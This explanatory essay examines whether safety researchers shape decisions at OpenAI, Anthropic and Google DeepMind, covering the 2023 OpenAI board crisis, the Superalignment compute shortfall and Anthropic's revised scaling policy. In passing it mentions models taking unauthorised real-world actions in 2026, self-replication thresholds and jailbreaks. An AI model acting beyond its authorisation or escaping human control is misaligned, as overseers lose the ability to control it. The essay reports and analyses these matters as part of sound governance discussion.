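# Do safety researchers influence decisions at frontier AI companies from the inside?

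## What would count as influence, and why do people disagree about it?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. All three employ safety researchers, who work mainly to reduce the dangers of the company's AI, either through technical work or by writing policy. These dangers range from criminals using a model to make biological weapons to people losing control of AI much smarter than themselves. Many safety researchers think the industry is moving too fast, but took their jobs partly in the hope that someone inside the company could shape what its leaders do. Others who share their fears think that hope is naive or worse.

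### Three ways to change a decision

A person or group influences a company decision if the decision would have been different without them. This is often hard to establish. Suppose a researcher argues for delaying a model and the company delays it. If the company would have delayed it anyway, because the product was buggy or a rival had fallen behind, the researcher had no influence, however good the argument was.

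The easiest way to meet this condition is to do safety work that leadership already wants, because nobody has to give anything up. A team that invents a better filter against misuse changes a decision if the company ships the filter and would otherwise have shipped something worse. It is harder to persuade leaders to delay a release, lose a customer, or divert compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) that a product team wanted. Formal power, by contrast, is a legal right to make or block a decision, such as a board vote, and whoever holds it can in principle act without persuading the executives. The OpenAI directors who tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 had this power.

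People in this debate often treat evidence of one kind of influence as evidence of another. A company that publishes a lot of good safety research has shown that its leaders want safety research, but not that they would delay a profitable model on a researcher's advice.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

Former employees talk most freely about life inside these companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, described a very high bar for any decision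 that might let Anthropic fall behind.

The three accounts agree, which is some evidence that they are accurate. But they all come from people who had decided to leave, and only Benton worked on the safety team. Coxon did research on training models, and Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh also points out that few people leave Anthropic, so few come to see it from outside.

Successes are harder to see. If a safety researcher talks an executive out of a risky release in a meeting, the public sees neither the meeting nor the release, and the company has little reason to advertise how close it came. Confidentiality rules also restrict what the researcher can disclose. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he may write freely about AI in general but needs the company's approval to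 publish anything about his own work there.

Failures have also stayed hidden because people kept quiet about them. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or even mention that the agreements existed, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, since revised) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good.

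Employees also commonly hold company shares or options, so a safety researcher who wins an argument that costs the company money may personally lose money too. This gives outsiders a reason to discount positive reports from current staff. Negative reports deserve more weight, and there are some. Nolan notes that two research leads still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. But they were vouching for how dangerous the technology is, and their statements don't show whether either of them had ever changed a decision.

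### What 80,000 Hours advises

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours listed the "possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance, security, and standards" as one of three advantages of working at a leading AI lab. But it added that most employees would not influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior or likely to become so, though a good employee might become part of the lab's conscience.

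80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise this advice, and says it made the main changes that August. Events since the first version had made its staff more worried about such jobs. The worst of these events were at OpenAI: the attempt to remove Altman and the resignations from the Superalignment team. That team worked on how to control AI much smarter than people, and reportedly never got the compute OpenAI had promised. The revised advice no longer listed the chance to shape a lab's approach as an advantage, and said that "some" roles, rather than "many", had a high potential for impact. It also added a disadvantage, that financial and social incentives can make it harder to think objectively about risk.

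80,000 Hours now says that wanting to affect a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though influence can be a bonus for someone who plans to do good in another way. It warns that internal complaints and resignations will in many cases make no difference or will backfire. It also advises applicants to discount what employees tell them, since people who work at a company tend to believe in its decisions.

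80,000 Hours still recommends some of these jobs. It argues that a safety researcher inside gets stronger models, more compute and better collaborators, and can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. It stopped listing OpenAI jobs with only a loose connection to safety, but its staff defended the remaining ones as worth doing even if the people in them lacked political power. In effect, it still counts on influence through the work itself, but no longer on influence through political power. The change from 2023 is also smaller than the two lists of advantages suggest, because 80,000 Hours was already telling most readers then not to expect much say.

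### The case for joining

Holden Karnofsky is more hopeful, but he has conflicts of interest. He works at Anthropic, is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, and through her has a large financial stake in the company. He also co-founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. He brought up the marriage and the job himself in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, and added that he could not have offered a nonprofit any independence.

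Karnofsky thinks too many of the people building AI do not believe in the risks, or do not mind them, for the race to be a prisoner's dilemma. Many people who worry about AI do see it that way. They think every company would like to slow down but none dares to do it alone, so anyone who joins a racing company is part of the problem. If Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, Karnofsky expects its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting people who want to be at the frontier. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly, while the remaining companies took the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to go slower, but he thinks that would be a bad trade.

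So he asks what a company can do for safety without dropping out of the race, and gives several answers.

A company can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for rivals to copy. Karnofsky's example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). Making such a defence work takes effort, and making it cheap enough for other companies takes more. The model for this approach is a farm animal welfare campaign that Open Philanthropy funded. Advocates asked grocers and restaurant chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly because the change cost them little. Karnofsky estimates compliance with the pledges at about half, maybe more.

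It can also try out policies on itself that regulators could later require of everyone. This matters to him because he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government. And it can collect and publish evidence of what advanced AI does, both in tests and in ordinary use, which works even if no rival copies anything it does.

Wiblin called the burden that all this puts on the company a "safety tax". Karnofsky replied that the burden is partly offset because it draws some of Anthropic's best people, who want to take it on and whose talent gives the company room to spare. When Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might soon use up that room, Karnofsky called it "a very strong possibility". He also warned listeners not to base their trust in any company on a single governance mechanism or set of published safety rules.

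This case for influence depends very little on persuading Anthropic's leaders to make a large sacrifice. It rests mostly on safety work that they already want and that other companies then imitate. That makes it stronger than critics tend to allow, but if companies would have adopted a measure for profit anyway, safety researchers who promoted it cannot claim to have changed the decision. Karnofsky's favourite precedent, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raises this problem. The method, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, spread across the whole industry. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people say it spread because it made AI more useful and was never really about safety.

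Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model, and the written principles behind it. He thought this might be the best way he could help, and he wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had been writing about. He thought, without much confidence, that Anthropic was good for the world on balance. Some useful work can only be done well at a frontier company, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the results, and he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

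He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He knows of no adequate plan, at Anthropic or anywhere else, for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and he would support a global halt until people understood how to do it. He writes that Anthropic may at some point have good reason to drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic does good at a heavy commercial cost. So, like Karnofsky, he did not join on the assumption that he could persuade the company to accept such costs.

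### The case against

Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks even this is self-deception. When Carlsmith announced his move, she commented with one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. She had already argued in April 2025 that one concerned person who joins a thousand-person company, with investors to satisfy and a race to run, is not going to change it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way" (*Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore 2025).

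She thought differently in 2016, when the companies were small, and favoured placing safety people at OpenAI. She sees ChatGPT as the turning point, because it gave the companies an extremely valuable product and a race to win. She worries most that people who work at the companies, hope to, or have friends there stop speaking out. If the safety people inside all quit at once, she expects almost nothing would change at the companies, while the movement outside would become clearer and stronger.

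Several people disagreed under her post. One said that inevitable corruption did not match what they had seen, and argued that safety research from Google DeepMind gets attention that the same work from an unknown group would not. Hubinger is better evidence against her, because his job has not made him complacent or quiet. He leads alignment science (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, and Benton, whom he used to manage, says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade. In September 2026, Hubinger publicly said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

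But a milder version of Elmore's claim still holds. In Zarkesh's account, people at Anthropic still fear AI but now conclude that if they are the careful ones, they had better stay ahead. Zarkesh says the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. Sincere belief in the danger doesn't prevent this kind of shift, because that belief is what leads people to want to stay ahead.

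Other critics care more about what the company gains than about what happens to the employee. Remmelt (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that visible safety teams help these companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers, while the safety work cannot keep up. Anyone who accepts this has to weigh a small influence on safety against a contribution to faster AI development. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another critic answers "No" to every enquiry about jobs at these companies, arguing that the companies' main product is research that hastens superhuman AI.

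Derek Shiller replied to Remmelt by asking whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Shiller argued that even researchers with no say can keep track of what is going on, talk to colleagues over lunch and make them take the risks more seriously, leave a paper trail, blow the whistle, and be in place if internal politics shift. Remmelt conceded that whistleblowing would make a difference but doubted that it would happen. Karnofsky relies on the same recruiting effect that Remmelt complains about. Both think a reputation for safety attracts talent, but they disagree about what the company then does with that talent.

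The most pessimistic argument is about commercial pressure and doesn't depend on anyone's character. A frontier model takes enormous amounts of money and compute, and investors and compute suppliers expect a return. A company that puts safety first when safety is expensive will therefore lose their support and fall behind, leaving only companies that put profit first at the frontier. Remmelt's examples of this pressure include OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. Karnofsky partly agrees, because he also expects capital to flow to whoever keeps racing. His answer, again, is that talent gives a company some room to resist this pressure, and cheap safety measures need little room. I think the dispute is about how much room there is, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

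### What events could settle

If Karnofsky is right, rivals should adopt safety measures developed at Anthropic before any law requires them to, including measures that do nothing for sales. There is some early support for this. 80,000 Hours judges that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Karnofsky's argument would fail if only the profitable measures spread, or if Anthropic dropped the costly ones as competition increased. It would not fail just because Anthropic refused to pause on its own, since he never predicted such a pause. Speaking for himself, he said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask what stopping would achieve.

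Karnofsky also told Wiblin that almost nothing would change if everyone in the industry said what they really thought about slowing down. A year later, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. So the wish to be able to slow down is more common, and held by more senior people, than Karnofsky's description of an industry eager to race implies. Still, the signatories did not commit any company to anything, and the people Karnofsky had named as unlikely to share that wish were Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and AI developers in China.

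If Elmore is right, people who join will say less, or say it more softly, as the years pass. Carlsmith wrote down his views before he started, which makes this easy to check in his case. Remmelt's test is whether employees expose reckless practices while they still work there. Hubinger and Marks came close to meeting it, but they spoke about the danger in general and revealed no particular malpractice.

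The argument from investors makes the strongest prediction, that no company will accept a large, avoidable loss for safety and remain at the frontier. One clear exception would disprove it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, which Nolan attributes partly to employees' rising alarm. But the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, which might have forced any management to pause. OpenAI began training a new and significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

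## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove Sam Altman in November 2023?

In November 2023 one of the six members of OpenAI's board was a safety researcher, Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist and co-led its Superalignment team. On 17 November he and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever then signed a letter asking for Altman's return, and Altman had his job back within five days of the dismissal.

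Much of the inside story comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Sutskever testified in a pretrial deposition in October 2025 and again in court in May 2026, when jurors also heard from other former directors and executives. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled anyone.

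### What the board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a for-profit arm to raise money for compute, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, benefits humanity. They had no duty to maximise profit for investors. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

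The directors could therefore dismiss Altman without anyone's permission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job. He said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

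A single director could do much less. Holden Karnofsky sat on the board when OpenAI was setting up its for-profit arm. He objected that the deal badly undervalued the nonprofit, but the conversion went ahead. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Karnofsky voted against it but that the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

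The board also depended on Altman for information. Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure needed management to keep directors informed. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and fellow director, said she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to live coverage of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). This didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board not knowing much.

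### The year before the vote

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call it planning, because it had not seemed feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, for various reasons, leaving Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the founder of Quora. Sutskever and the three independents had enough votes to remove Altman if they all agreed.

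Ilya Sutskever took his concerns to the board's three independent directors, who asked for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to the three directors as a disappearing message, but not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

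Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). One of the memo's charges was that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go to the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release.

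OpenAI's lawyer went through this charge with Sutskever in the deposition. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice Altman had supposedly misreported, or to several other people named in the memo. He said that speaking to them hadn't occurred to him because he fully believed Murati, and that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. Toner and McCauley had complaints of their own, but the written case depended heavily on one executive, Murati, and it would be hard to defend in public unless she defended it too.

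### From the vote to the letter

Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being removed. In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the statement came out. The directors also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

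OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit board that cares more about its mission than its company can coherently take that view. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think the situation was that extreme.

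That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Altman's side was more active than the board. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati wanted Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming platform Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would set up a subsidiary for Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them.

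### Why the letter worked

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though other outlets give slightly lower counts. They wanted the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They also wrote that Microsoft had promised positions for all of them, according to Gulf News.

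Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to quit less risky to sign and more believable to the board. Without it, more than 700 people would have been threatening to look for work in the same week. According to California Insider, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment.

The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI rather than to leave with him. The investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and some employees stood to make millions. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that the offer was due to close at the start of December, that nobody had wired the money, and that the deal would almost certainly fall through without Altman. Signing the letter improved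 the employees' chances of selling their shares, and if the letter failed, they could still go to Microsoft.

Many of the employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft might never have gone. Current and former employees later told Business Insider that the threat had been a bluff and that some people felt pressure to sign the letter, according to Wccftech. Best of AI, summarising the same article, adds that Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay but that employees doubted it would match their equity. The directors could not safely test whether the threat was real. If they had held firm and the employees had left, the nonprofit would have been in charge of an empty company, while its former staff built AI at Microsoft with no nonprofit board above them.

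Investors also pushed for Altman's return, so the letter may not have been decisive. But investors could not vote the directors out, and their strongest forms of pressure depended on the staff. Microsoft's offer gave it leverage only if employees might accept, and Thrive's money mattered mainly because employees wanted it. By then, Toner thought the board could either undo the firing or let the company fall apart. The board stopped resisting the next day.

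### How the safety staff acted

Sutskever called his signature a "Hail Mary". "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, as quoted by Observer. He also had a lot of money at stake. By May 2026 his shares were worth about $7 billion. He testified that he had not worried that weekend about losing them, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth then. He had put the shares at risk himself by voting to fire Altman, which counts slightly in his favour, but he hadn't foreseen the revolt.

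Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher on a team that prepared for AGI, signed for a different reason. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial, she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. This was a reasonable choice for one person to make. It also shows that the signatures reveal little about what people thought of Altman, since someone who distrusted him could still prefer his return to the alternative.

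In a copy of the letter with 702 names, Gizmodo found that several staff who later quit, and who had either spoken out about safety or worked on key safety teams, had signed late or not at all. Nine people who had co-written an OpenAI paper on interpretability (research into what goes on inside a model) still worked there, but only five of them had signed by about that point, when roughly 90 percent of the company had. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, did not sign, though he too thought the board should resign. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he objected to details of the letter, in particular that it did not ask for the new board to be independent.

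These numbers are small, and a late signature may only mean that someone was asleep or travelling. The numbers suggest that safety staff were less keen on the letter than their colleagues were, but not that they rallied to the board. Only 23 people in the whole company were missing from the final count, so the board had no sizeable group of employees on its side.

### Safety or honesty?

In one common account, directors who cared about safety tried to restrain a reckless company and failed because of money and loyalty. A Fortune (2024) article based on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had since left OpenAI, described the three directors who lost their seats as focused on AGI safety. Altman's allies told a similar story but blamed effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who fear AI.

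Toner, one of the directors, testified that no single act had led to the firing and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and she did not describe a fight over one dangerous model. In recorded testimony, Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

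Safety was still a factor, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. A board cannot oversee safety unless it can trust what it is told about safety reviews, whatever its members think about the pace of AI development. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review. The directors also learned from an employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had released an early version of a model in India without completing a required safety review.

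Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said there had been "misunderstandings" but that he "was not trying to deceive the board", and he criticised how the directors had handled his removal. Bret Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, testified that Altman has been forthright with him. Murati said the problems with Altman continued after he came back.

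Plenty of evidence suggests that the board handled the firing badly. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation of the lack of candour. Murati thought the process could not be trusted. Even Sutskever said that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and taken "legal advice that wasn't very good", as reported in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

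But a better explanation might not have saved the decision. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, and Murati, who supplied most of its evidence, knew that evidence best. Both still signed the letter, preferring Altman's return to the collapse of the company.

It might have helped more if Murati had told the staff on the first day that much of the evidence was hers. Toner testified that Murati was not interested in doing so. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner as saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". An interim chief executive who defended the firing might have kept the letter from becoming nearly unanimous, though the share sale would still have given employees a reason to sign. On this evidence, the board fired Altman over concerns about his honesty and its ability to oversee him. It failed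 mainly because employees had far more to gain from his return than from the board's survival, and its silence made it easier for them to side with him.

### What happened to oversight

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. The new directors were Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard. Altman had proposed this same board in a text to Nadella, with Taylor to handle an investigation. Microsoft was an investor with no vote, but Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. WIRED reported that they vetoed at least two, though Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions. Campbell said she was concerned that the new members lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

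The departing directors had insisted on an inquiry into the allegations against Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not release a full report. Altman said that every director who joined after his reinstatement had heard the findings in an oral briefing. In reporting that thezvi quotes, a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

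thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, calls the investigation "mostly fake". Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The evidence that could have vindicated either the old board or Altman stayed private until Musk's lawsuit brought some of it out.

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. The nonprofit now owns 26 percent of the company, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

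Staff had pushed OpenAI toward caution before. In its early years, executives discussed a plan to raise money by playing governments off against one another, so that no country could risk not funding the company. They dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley, an employee who was appalled by the plan, said Altman always seemed to care more about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the idea.

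A few people were enough in that earlier case, when the company was small and the plan had not been carried out, but reversing the board's decision in 2023 took nearly all the employees. When most employees agree, they can overturn a decision that the board had the legal right to make, and OpenAI's employees did so to restore Altman as chief executive. At Anthropic, trustees elect most of the directors, but those directors would also need employees who were willing to stay. Sutskever waited a year for the right majority on OpenAI's board, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he tried to find out during that time what the other employees would do.

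## Do safety teams get the compute and the rules they ask for?

In July 2023, four months before its board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. It gave the team four years to find a way to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it would set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the problem. Leike said on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

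### What 20 percent could mean

"Secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had lined up by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more. "Over the next four years" was vaguer. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute. The team might expect 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in all, which is 5 a year. If the company's total then doubled every year, either amount would soon be a small part of it:

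| Year | OpenAI's total | Share at 20 units a year | Share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

OpenAI also promised the compute for work on the problem, not specifically for the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, and it could have counted their compute towards the 20 percent.

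### What the team got

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One said the company never told the team how it would calculate the amount, and could have given it 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth year.

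OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share was far smaller than it had expected. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

The team lasted only ten months, and falling short of 20 percent in that time would not by itself break a promise of 5 units a year, let alone one that left most of the compute to the end. Interviews published in April 2026 are more damaging. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. In the illustration above, that share would equal 5 units only if OpenAI's total had already grown to between 250 and 500. One researcher said most of the team's compute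 was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

Leike reportedly complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, the arithmetic hardly matters, because Murati was telling one of the team's leaders that OpenAI would not keep its promise, rather than defending a lenient reading of it.

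Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute, never returned to work after voting to dismiss Altman. The team thus lost its advocate in a dispute that was mostly about something else.

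In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. At least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders.

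Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. That approach is defensible, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

The promise did help OpenAI keep people, and Leike later called it "a pretty effective retention tool". Altman had also told a PhD student at Berkeley that he was thinking of committing a billion dollars to the alignment problem, perhaps as a prize for researchers anywhere. The student took leave to join OpenAI, and Altman then dropped the prize in favour of an in-house team. This resembles Remmelt's accusation that safety teams help a company recruit while the safety work falls behind.

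### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can quietly give a safety team too little in a quarterly budget, but it has to break or rewrite a published rule in public. Anthropic adopted the best-known rules of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

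Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal it. Before releasing one, it had to have experts intensively test the safeguards against misuse. If its ability to build stronger models outpaced these precautions, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing development, delaying releases, or both. It specified in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

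*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming a British government proposal, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

That May 2025 version also made ASL-3 easier to meet. Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, and began applying ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Karnofsky says some staff had thought the standard was meant to stop even technical employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. He may well be right, but Anthropic would have had to delay something to keep the stricter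 standard.

### The 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it must make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk before going on. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must match their safety. Neither rule applies in a close race where even one of those competitors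 can't make that case, and Anthropic says it is preparing for this kind of race. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, though any company can do that without a policy.

In return, Anthropic required itself to publish Risk Reports on its models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals. It will publicly grade its progress toward these goals, but says they are not hard commitments.

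Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models, such as security against the best state hackers. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The board approved the revision unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which also quotes Kaplan.

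### Who wanted the change

Karnofsky pushed for the rewrite of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) for a year and led the work on it. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of such policies and pitch it to companies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP and began pushing for a rewrite the following month. "I take significant responsibility for this change," he wrote.

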